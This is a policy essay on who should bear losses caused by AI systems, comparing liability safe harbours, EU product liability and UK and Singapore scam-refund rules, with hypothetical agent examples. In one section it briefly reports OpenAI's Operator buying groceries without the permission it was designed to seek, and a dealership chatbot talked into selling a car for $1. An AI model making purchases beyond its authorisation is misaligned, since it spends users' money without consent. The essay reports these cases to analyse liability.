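The card rule put liability on merchants without the safeguard and relieved those with it. No AI law yet does both. American bills have mostly tried to reward AI firms for adopting safeguards, and nearly all of those rewards have stalled or disappeared. European product law and an old doctrine of American negligence law make it easier to win a case against a firm that left out a safeguard, but only if the law already required that safeguard.

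To compare these laws and bills, suppose a patient asks an AI dosing app how much of a blood thinner to take. The app recommends ten times the right dose, and the patient's injuries cost $200,000. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient has to prove that the developer or the deployer was careless.

### How California dropped its presumption

Under California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The bill first called these bodies multistakeholder regulatory organizations and later IVOs. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill originally covered how long occupational therapists must keep their records, and that its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced that text with the certification scheme by late March 2025.

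In the March version, a certificate was an affirmative defence. A defendant sued for personal injury or property damage could escape liability by proving that the AI system was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's first hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes this as near total immunity. In its example, a company buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The dosing patient would also recover nothing, even if the developer had never tested the app on blood thinners.

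This proposal went well beyond the EMV liability shift because a certificate would have protected its holder from liability for every kind of physical harm, leaving the loss with the injured person rather than a card issuer.

At the hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Deployers and users lost their protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it.

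The presumption would probably have helped developers much less than it sounds, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. If the patient's expert testified that the developer had skipped an obvious test, the presumption could stop applying, and the case would proceed much as it would without the bill. The presumption might still have ended weak claims sooner and lowered settlements.

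The Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May 2025 with the presumption still in it (Plural Policy, 2025). According to the committee's analysis, the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make them more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 for each day in court. A rule that favoured defendants seems unlikely to encourage lawsuits, though arguments over certificates could well have made trials longer.

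McNerney removed the presumption by amendment on 5 January 2026 (date from FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, 2026). The same amendments moved the choice of certifiers from the attorney general to a new state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the amended bill but does not explain why the presumption was removed.

Opposition is the most likely reason the presumption was removed. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates had attacked this legal protection, while business groups had attacked the certification scheme. Removing the presumption addressed only the first group's objection. By July 2026, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). One of those associations, TechNet, had complained in January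 that the scheme lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, because without legal protection a developer would pay for certification only if its customers or insurers cared about it.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an independent verification organization (IVO) and when it should lose that status. An IVO may charge the firms it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

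The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has only two provisions about lawsuits, and neither creates a defence, a presumption or automatic liability. Under the first, the law does not make a firm liable solely because it failed to meet a standard. Under the second, when someone sues over harm from AI, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

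The second provision changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. In the dosing case, the developer could show the jury its audit, and the patient could reply that the auditor never looked at blood thinners.

The first provision is the opposite of a liability shift, because a missing audit alone does not make a firm liable. A claimant could still use the missing audit as evidence that the firm was careless.

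It isn't yet clear which standards will count. The June 2026 version required a state commission to publish two levels of standard, one for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The signed version instead requires the agency to set criteria for the IVOs, drawing on existing standards, and to convene working groups to identify more standards.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, CIO Dive reported. It requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which auditors must register before selling covered audits. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and the public can report misconduct. The legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes no rule about who pays when an audited system hurts someone. The two laws resemble the federal FRONTIER Act in this respect, since that bill would license IVOs without changing who bears the losses.

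### Immunity in exchange for documents

Two other American bills offered developers more than SB 813 did in its final form, and asked mainly for paperwork in return.

The first is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving their clients. The developer would be immune from civil liability for these errors if it published three things:

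- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limits and protections against errors;
- the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behaviour;
- clear guidance for professionals about known weaknesses and suitable uses.

The RISE Act's immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. If a doctor had used the dosing app to write the prescription, the patient could sue the doctor but probably not the developer. If the patient had used the app without a doctor, the Act would not apply.

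This makes some sense, because a doctor can often recognise a dose that is ten times too high, especially after reading about the app's weaknesses. But publishing a weakness does not fix it, and usually only the developer can. The bill also gives developers 30 days to update their documents after discovering a new kind of failure. If a developer learned on 1 March that its app miscalculated children's doses, a child injured on 20 March might have no claim against the developer unless a court found its silence reckless.

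The RISE Act's proposed start date, 1 December 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

The second bill, Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its tests.

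No outside body would have to check any of this. The protocol must explain whether and how the developer will use third parties to assess the model's risks, so a developer could apparently meet that requirement by saying it will use none. The bill also sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could write a protocol that promises very little and easily follow it.

Strangely, the threshold could shield a careless developer from liability when the harm is greater. Victims could sue under ordinary law if the developer's model helped someone cause $900 million of damage with a chemical weapon, but the developer could owe them nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion.

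OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Miller (2026) reports in *It's just a bill* that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support its liability protection and had backed the bill for other reasons. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, its latest deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

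Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with support from both companies. It requires the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and pay for outside audits. SB 315 grew out of an earlier bill that would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The signed law gives individuals no right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*.

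### Ohio's cybersecurity precedent

Ohio already has a safe harbour for software security. Its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defence to tort suits alleging that poor security caused a data breach. To qualify, a business must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The statute lists the frameworks, including those of the US standards agency NIST and the international ISO 27000 series.

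Two features of the Ohio law would be useful for AI. The programme has to suit the firm's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, so a dentist's office does not need the same safeguards as a bank. When a framework's publisher revises it, the firm has a year to comply with the new version, which deals with changing standards better than a fixed list of safeguards would.

The law also lets a business rely on the payment card industry's data security standard, but only if the business conforms to another listed framework as well.

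Ohio's legislature stated that the law was meant to encourage voluntary improvement and did not set a minimum standard or make other businesses liable. The law therefore copies only the part of the EMV rule that protects businesses that adopt safeguards. A hospital with no security programme faces the same lawsuit after a breach as it would have faced in 2017, before the law passed.

The defence is also harder to use than the merchants' defence, which rested on a code in the payment record. A business in Ohio may have to prove that a long programme "reasonably" conformed to a framework and that it was following the programme when the breach happened. Courts appear to have had few chances to apply the defence, so nobody can be sure how much protection it gives. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects firms only from punitive damages, so victims can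 still recover their actual losses.

### Are safe harbours a good idea?

The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 in 2025 argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate, but that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Legal protection would give developers a reason to meet them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the predictability of a voluntary scheme but warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith. A related argument in Lummis's bill is that uncertainty about liability slows the use of AI in medicine, law and finance.

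Critics think the protection would make firms less careful. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and the problem would be worse for deployers. Only intentional misconduct could defeat the defence, and evidence that a deployer knew of a danger might help to prove intent, so a deployer would be legally safer if it never investigated.

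A coalition of consumer and children's groups raised the case of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If the drone was certified that day, its developer would escape liability even if the attorney general was already removing the certifier for breaking the rules. The certifier would face no penalty beyond losing its designation. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, also hoped to become a certifier.

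Illinois SB 3444 drew similar criticism. Anat Lior told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual test for companies doing highly dangerous work, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that the bill would give developers near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

The critics are right about both of these bills, which offered protection against a wide range of harm. SB 3444 also required no tested safeguard. Their argument is weaker against a narrow safe harbour, under which a firm would still know beforehand how much protection a safeguard brings. If a certificate for a refund limit protected an airline only against claims about refunds above that limit, the airline would know what was covered and would still have to worry about everything else its agent did.

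Business groups had different objections. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted to know what SB 813 meant by "heightened care" and "significant harm". TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead of creating new ones. Defining those terms or using established bodies would have made the trigger more like the chip standard, which left much less room for argument.

### Europe's presumption of defect

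The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closest to penalising a missing safeguard. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so it covers AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

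The directive covers only losses suffered by natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use professionally. It does not cover a wrongly refused loan or a lost place in a fitness class.

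A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes the first and third easier to prove. In the dosing case, the patient could use it as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
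2. The test results show that the developer skipped validation that EU law requires for medical software. The court presumes a defect if the requirement was intended to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered.
3. An overdose is the kind of damage that typically follows from such a defect, so the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
4. The developer can try to rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the app recommended the right dose and the patient misread it.

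The patient would still have to prove the injury and its cost. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The directive's introduction gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

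The second step resembles the card rule in that the missing safeguard has to relate to the harm. A merchant without a chip terminal had to pay for counterfeit fraud but not for online fraud. Similarly, if the developer had broken only a rule about protecting the app from hackers, that breach would not help the patient prove a defect in the dosing advice.

But an AI developer in Europe can rebut the presumption, unlike a merchant without a chip terminal. It may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states can remove this defence.

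The presumption also requires a breach of a mandatory rule. Medical software is already subject to many such rules. For other AI systems, the main source would be the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements, some until as late as August 2028. Claimants can't rely on them until they apply, and failing to adopt a voluntary standard such as AIUC-1 would not trigger the presumption.

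A developer that meets every requirement can still be liable. The court considers safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but a compliant product may be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The developer also can't use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person, which removes one of the main ways software firms shift losses to their customers.

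### The directive that Europe withdrew

The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims, so it could have reached deployers and harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. It would also have helped companies bringing claims.

Its central rule was a presumption about causation. The claimant first had to show that the defendant had breached a duty of care intended to prevent that kind of damage, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage. If it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, the court would presume that it had.

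A rejected job applicant might have used this rule against an employer that ignored the developer's instructions for supervising a recruitment system. The applicant would have had to show that the breach probably affected the rejection, but not exactly how it changed the system's calculation. The employer could then have tried to prove that the breach made no difference.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Courts now decide these cases under each country's own fault rules. The revised Product Liability Directive still helps people with physical injuries prove their claims, but most people with purely financial losses will not get the help the proposal would have given them.

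### When breaking a safety law proves negligence

American courts have long used missing safeguards to decide who was careless. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent, without further proof of carelessness. The statute must be designed to prevent the type of accident that happened, and the victim must be someone it was designed to protect.

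In *Martin v. Herzog*, a New York case from 1920, a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights required by law. His widow sued the driver of the car and won at trial, but the state's highest court held that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself. Because a victim's negligence barred recovery at the time, the widow lost the award, and the loss shifted from the driver of the car to the family of the man who had omitted the safeguard.

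The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) shows a limit on liability for omitting a required safeguard. A shipowner failed to provide the pens that the law required for carrying sheep, and a storm washed the animals overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the law was meant to stop disease from spreading among livestock, so the owner of the sheep could not rely on it to claim for their drowning.

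The doctrine varies by state. California courts presume that a person who breaks such a statute was negligent, but let that person rebut the presumption. Illinois courts treat the breach as evidence of negligence. In both states, the claimant still has to prove that the breach caused the harm. A party that obeyed the statute can still be found negligent, because a court can decide that reasonable care required more.

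A suitable statute is hard to find for AI. California's 2025 law on large AI models and Illinois SB 315 both require the biggest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A developer that promised to run a filter and then switched it off might have broken the law, and victims of a resulting cyberattack could try to use the breach in a negligence case. A court might refuse to allow this because it concluded that the legislature wanted only the state to enforce these laws. A patient injured by an overdose would have a more basic problem, because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks and an injury to one person is probably far outside their purpose.

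### Strict liability for catastrophes

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* is a draft law for legislators to adopt, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, whatever safeguards they had in place.

Catastrophic harm means more than $1 billion of property damage, at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The total can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months. Ordinary software firms, deployers and users would be exempt. Developers could not use contracts to make others cover their liability. A developer that releases a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or modified copies of it.

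Illinois SB 3444 uses almost the same threshold as the model bill but reaches the opposite result. If a careful developer's AI helped someone kill 150 people with a biological weapon, SB 3444 would protect the developer from liability as long as it had published and followed its protocol. The model bill would make the developer pay for all the harm, however good its safeguards were.

The institute argues that developing these models resembles blasting or storing explosives, because serious danger remains even when people take precautions. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The second argument is persuasive, although compulsory disclosure like that in the European directive would be a milder remedy. The first is harder to assess because the most powerful AI models don't have the long record of accidents that blasting has.

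Under this bill, a safeguard is worth buying only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. This avoids the danger that a developer will buy a certificate and do nothing more. But it also gives up the card rule's main attraction, because no list of safeguards would settle the developer's liability in advance.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred firms that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that they are not responsible because the system acted autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The rule applies regardless of safeguards, and the claimant still has to establish liability in the usual way.

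### How they compare with the card rule

"Ordinary law" in this table again means negligence, product liability and contract.

| Rule | Firm with the safeguard | Firm without it | Harm covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card rule | Merchant relieved | Merchant pays | Counterfeit fraud on chip cards | In force |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Immune unless misconduct was intentional | Ordinary law | Injury and property damage | Replaced in May 2025 |
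| SB 813, May 2025 version | Developer presumed careful | Ordinary law | Injury and property damage | Dropped in January 2026 |
| SB 813 as signed | Audit counts as evidence | Ordinary law | Any harm from AI | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| RISE Act | Developer immune unless reckless or worse | Ordinary law | Errors in professional services | Not enacted by its proposed start date |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developer immune unless reckless or worse | Ordinary law | Critical harms | Returned to committee in May 2026 |
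| Ohio Data Protection Act | Business has a defence | Ordinary law | Data breaches | In force |
| Product Liability Directive | Ordinary law | Defect presumed | Injury, property damage and lost data | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Ordinary law | Causal link presumed | Any harm that national fault rules cover | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Negligence per se | Ordinary law | Negligence proved, presumed or easier to show | Harm the statute aims to prevent | Established doctrine |
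| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developer pays | Developer pays | Catastrophic harm | Model legislation |

The card rule let merchants choose whether to adopt the safeguard. The other rules that put a firm at a disadvantage for lacking a safeguard all apply only where the law already requires that safeguard.

An AI liability shift would therefore need a new statute that imposed liability for omitting a voluntary safeguard. California has part of the framework, since SB 813 will create IVOs that developers are free to ignore. But legislators would have to reverse the provision that failing to meet a standard is not enough to establish liability. They would also have to decide which standard applied to which harm, which the signed law leaves largely to working groups.

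## Should the developer, the deployer or someone else bear the loss?

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to handle cancellations. The shop bought the agent from a developer and connected it to its order records and payment account. One week the agent charges 40 customers $150 each, $6,000 in total, for orders they have cancelled.

The safeguard for this harm could be a payment check, a program outside the model that blocks any charge or refund that doesn't match the order records. The developer would have to supply a certified check with the agent, and the shop would have to leave it on, keep accurate records and give the agent only the access it needs.

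| Who pays for the wrong charges? | Shop did its part | Shop did not do its part |
|---|---|---|
| Developer supplied a certified check | Ordinary law decides | Shop |
| Developer supplied no certified check | Developer | Unsettled, because both failed |

Two of these cells are easy. The shop pays if it turned off the check because it slowed down refunds, and the developer pays if it sold the agent without a check to a shop that kept perfect records. In the other two cells, the card rule leaves the loss with the issuer, but under an AI rule there is no issuer to bear it.

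The agent could also make the opposite mistake and refund $6,000 to people who had returned nothing. The shop itself would then lose the money, so a liability shift would help it only if the developer had left out the check.

### When both did their part

Suppose neither firm omitted a safeguard. The check was running and the records were in order, but the agent misread the 40 cancellations as requests for a later delivery date. The orders still looked open, so the check let the charges through.

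The customers are in a fairly good position. The shop took money it wasn't owed, and a customer who paid by card can dispute the charge through her bank. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia also refused to let Air Canada blame its chatbot for wrong advice, and held the airline responsible. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how the chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, when the airline required him to apply before travelling.

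The shop can therefore refund its customers first, as a card issuer does, because it knows who they are and has their money. It doesn't have to wait until someone works out why the agent failed. If the developer turns out to have omitted its safeguard, the shop can then recover the loss from the developer. But a small furniture shop can't spread a bad week's losses over millions of accounts the way a bank can.

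Strangers, such as the customer who lost a place in the fitness class, are harder to protect because they have no shop to ask for a refund. Haykel discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund could cover cases in which every firm complied. But someone would have to pay into it, and a firm whose contribution didn't depend on its record would gain little by preventing more harm.

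### When the shop uses its own check

A shop may prefer its own payment check to the developer's, perhaps because it already uses one for its human staff. If the shop's check is not certified, the shop should bear the loss, since the developer supplied a check that met the standard. If the shop's check is certified and was running, nobody omitted a safeguard and ordinary law applies.

An update can disrupt this arrangement. Suppose the developer changes the format of the agent's payment requests, and the shop's check stops recognising them. The check is still certified and switched on, but it no longer blocks anything. Under one workable rule, the developer would pay if it gave no warning of the change, and the shop would pay if it had 30 days' notice and didn't retest. The developer would have to keep records of its notices, and the shop would have to keep records of its tests.

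### How Britain and Singapore divide scam losses

Payment regulators have already had to divide losses among firms that could each have prevented them. Britain's rule covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a bank transfer. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, describes the rule's main features. Since October 2024 the victim's bank or payment firm has had to refund eligible losses of up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. Victims can lose their refund if they took too little care, and the firm that refunds them may deduct up to £100.

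The firms split the loss equally, regardless of which had better fraud controls. The scheme also keeps the victim's refund separate from that split. The furniture shop could do the same by refunding its customers first. In the first nine months, firms resolved 84 per cent of claims within five business days, according to the PSR.

Singapore goes through the firms' duties in order. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). It covers phishing scams in which a thief uses a fake website to take over a customer's account. The order appears in IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, an infographic from the country's telecoms and media regulator:

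1. The bank pays the full loss if it breached any of its duties, such as notifying customers of outgoing payments.
2. If the bank met all its duties, the telecoms company pays the full loss if it breached one of its own, such as filtering scam text messages.
3. If both complied, the customer receives nothing under the framework.

The bank is first in line to bear the loss because it holds the customer's money. The telecoms company has a smaller role. WongPartnership explained that under the 2023 proposal it would pay only if the scam came by text message. A customer who gets nothing can still go to a dispute resolution centre or to court, according to Mondaq. The Association of Banks in Singapore says banks may also make goodwill payments, up to the full loss if the scam was completely outside the customer's control.

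The table applies both methods to the shop's $6,000 of wrong charges.

| What went wrong | Equal split | Shop first in order | Developer first in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm failed | $3,000 each | Customers bear $6,000 | Customers bear $6,000 |
| Only the shop failed | $3,000 each | Shop pays $6,000 | Shop pays $6,000 |
| Only the developer failed | $3,000 each | Developer pays $6,000 | Developer pays $6,000 |
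| Both failed | $3,000 each | Shop pays $6,000 | Developer pays $6,000 |

The equal split protects customers every time, but it weakens each firm's reason to prevent the loss. Suppose the payment check would cost the developer $4,000 a year and prevent all $6,000 of wrong charges. The developer would save only $3,000, its half of the loss, so it would leave the check out unless the shop paid extra.

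Checking each firm's duty in order avoids this problem if the first firm does what it should. If shops come first and are often careless, a developer can omit its check and rarely pay. Putting the developer first makes it pay for its own omission whatever the shop did, so it has a strong reason to supply the check. Once the developer supplies it, a careless shop bears the loss. This order seems better for AI because there are far fewer developers than shops and they are easier to supervise.

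### What the British rule achieved

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of Singapore's framework. In Britain, Frontier Economics found that the value of scams was about 21 per cent lower after the rule took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Victims recovered 65 per cent of their losses, up from 54 per cent. According to the PSR, they recovered 97 per cent on claims the rule covered.

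The evaluation's most relevant finding for AI is that firms strengthened their controls on incoming payments after the rule made the firms that receive scam payments bear half the loss. Under the earlier voluntary code, many sending firms refunded their customers, but receiving firms generally paid nothing. The rule gave receiving firms a new reason to look for criminals among their own customers. An AI developer whose contracts leave every loss with its customers is in a similar position to receiving firms before October 2024.

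It is harder to say how much of the fall in fraud the rule caused. Fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand, which Frontier Economics treats as evidence that the new incentives worked. But firms with an unusually bad 2023 might have improved anyway, and there was no control group, as with the card rule. The evaluation also couldn't measure long-running investment scams that victims had not yet discovered.

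Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. In a less certain calculation, Frontier Economics added £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million in case the rule had caused all of the recent increase in international scams, which it doesn't cover. The result ranged from a net loss of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because scams would otherwise have kept growing.

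The PSR reported no evidence that expecting a refund made customers significantly careless, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). This had been a common worry. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted objected that the rule charges only payment firms, although many scams begin on online platforms or by phone. A rule that charged only shops for their agents' mistakes could leave out the developer in the same way.

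### The case for each

The shop chose to let an AI agent charge its customers, when it could have had the agent only answer questions and left payments to staff. The shop knows that 40 charges on cancelled orders in one week is strange, while a developer with thousands of business customers may not notice them. If the shop pays for mistakes, it has a reason to think about this before it connects the agent to its payment account.

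Haykel describes a Chevrolet dealership that in 2023 put a chatbot on its website that was little more than ChatGPT. Users got the chatbot to agree to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. A general-purpose model doesn't come with information about which prices a particular dealership would accept, so the dealership was the natural party to set a limit.

A shop that deploys a model can't find out why it misreads cancellations or retrain it. The developer may see the same mistake at 500 shops and be able to correct it with one update. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. The reporter took some risk by logging the agent into his grocery account, but only OpenAI could fix the agent's failure to ask.

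Under the four-cell table, each firm pays for harm caused by the part it controls. That rule doesn't cover harm unrelated to either part, such as losses from bad advice given by an agent whose payment check works. Two recent economic models of who should pay for errors in general give different answers.

### If buyers can't see how accurate the model is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe. The system is reliable with some probability, and otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss. A system that is reliable 60 per cent of the time therefore gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The doctor can pay to check the answer, which may expose a bad one. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the doctor can't see whether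 it has.

If the doctor is liable for harm to patients, she makes the right choices about when to check and when to go ahead, because she bears all the costs. But the developer then spends nothing on reliability, because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see and it doesn't pay for the harm.

If the developer is liable, it invests, but less than would be ideal. The doctor may then check too little and take too many risks, since she loses only some of her reputation if the outcome is bad. When her reputation matters a lot, she may instead avoid a useful system because she knows she won't bother to check its answers.

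The better rule depends on how reliable the technology already is. In the paper's numerical example, the harm is five times what the doctor gains from the treatment, and a cheap check catches 80 per cent of bad answers. The formulas imply that making the doctor liable works better when the system starts out between about 14 and 65 per cent reliable. Above 65 per cent, making the developer liable works better, because further improvements are worth more than the doctor's checks. Below 14 per cent, nobody should use the system for this treatment.

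De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that resembles a liability shift: the developer pays if the doctor checked the system's answer, and the doctor pays if she didn't. The doctor may then check answers only to pass on the loss, even when the check costs more than it is worth. If the system becomes so reliable that she stops checking, the developer never has to pay and stops investing. Similarly, if a human approval step freed a shop from liability, the shop might pay someone to approve every refund, however small.

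The results depend heavily on the assumption that buyers can't see how accurate the system is. If they could, making the doctor liable would give both sides the right incentives, because she would pay more for a more accurate system. A certificate that reported a measured error rate would help buyers judge accuracy, but one showing only that a payment check was present would give them very little information about the model.

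The doctor can check each answer before she acts, but the furniture shop's agent charges customers within seconds. In the model, making the user liable can be the better rule only if it leads the user to check, so the model seems to support developer liability for fast-moving agents. However, it leaves out other precautions a shop could take, such as daily spending limits.

### If the developer can raise its fee

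*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over its fee. Each business can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. More spending means fewer accidents, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. In the basic version of the model, the businesses bear all the costs of accidents.

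Competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to gain an advantage over the others. But the developer may spend too little, because its work makes every business safer and it gets only part of the benefit through bargaining.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable for some of the accident costs. If the law merely moves existing liability from the businesses to the developer, the fee changes but safety spending and profits stay the same. Suppose a shop pays $5,000 a year for its agent and expects another $1,000 a year in liability. If the law moves $400 of that liability to the developer, the fee rises to $5,400 and the shop still pays $6,000 in total.

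The effect is different if the law creates new liability, for example by making the developer pay for some wrong charges that customers had been absorbing. The developer would have more reason to invest in preventing them, but the agent would also be less profitable, so everyone would have less reason to invest in it. Tsoy finds that the first effect is stronger if safety work can prevent most of the harm, but the second can be stronger if it can't.

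The two papers disagree largely because they make opposite assumptions about what buyers know. In Tsoy's model, each business knows how much the developer has spent on safety when they negotiate the fee. In the version with developer liability, they also negotiate how much the business will spend on safety. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the developer's spending is hidden and that the contract can't depend on whether the user checked. A large retailer with its own testing team may be closer to Tsoy's model. The furniture shop probably signed up online at a fixed price, knowing little about the developer's safety work. For small businesses like this, the law's choice of who is liable is therefore likely to matter.

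Tsoy's result also concerns ordinary errors that more safety data can reduce, and it assumes the businesses are alike. It gives little guidance about catastrophic harm.

### Contracts and small shops

A developer can also pass on a loss through an indemnity, a contract term in which the shop promises to cover claims against the developer. If the developer left out the payment check and owed the $6,000, it could recover the money from the shop. A liability shift that allowed this would affect only developers without an indemnity in their contracts.

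If indemnities were banned, the developer could still raise its price, but that would weaken the rule less than an indemnity does. A developer that supplies a good check expects to pay fewer claims, so it can charge less than a competitor that doesn't supply one. A shop can compare prices before it buys, but it may not notice an indemnity until something goes wrong.

Contracts can also move liability towards the developer. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to investing more, because the developer will have to pay if it doesn't. Banning every agreement about liability would prevent such promises. It would be enough to ban only terms that make a shop pay for the developer's own missing safeguard, perhaps with an exception for large companies that negotiate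 a lower price in return.

A shop with two employees can't negotiate terms or test an AI model. Its duty should be little more than leaving the payment check on, so the developer would have to supply it already switched on.

Some small shops will still turn off the check and be unable to pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which found that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer cover the part of a loss that the product's user can't pay. If the furniture shop owed $6,000 and had only $1,000, the developer would pay the other $5,000. That would encourage developers to make the check hard to turn off, but it might also encourage them to stop selling to small shops.

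### Models that anyone can download

If the furniture shop builds its agent from a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer may not know that the shop exists. The developer can't monitor the agent or make the shop install an update. If the download is free, it also can't recover the cost of liability through a fee.

In Tsoy's model, the availability of an open model lets businesses negotiate lower fees but doesn't change safety spending. If businesses actually rely on the open model, however, total safety effort is generally lower, because no developer is paying for further improvements that all the businesses share. This strengthens the case for making someone liable.

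Whoever gave the agent access to payments should be responsible for the payment check. The check sits outside the model, so it works equally well with open and closed models. If a software firm built the agent for the shop, that firm should count as the developer in the four-cell table. If the shop built the agent itself, it has both the developer's and the deployer's duties and pays if it neglects either.

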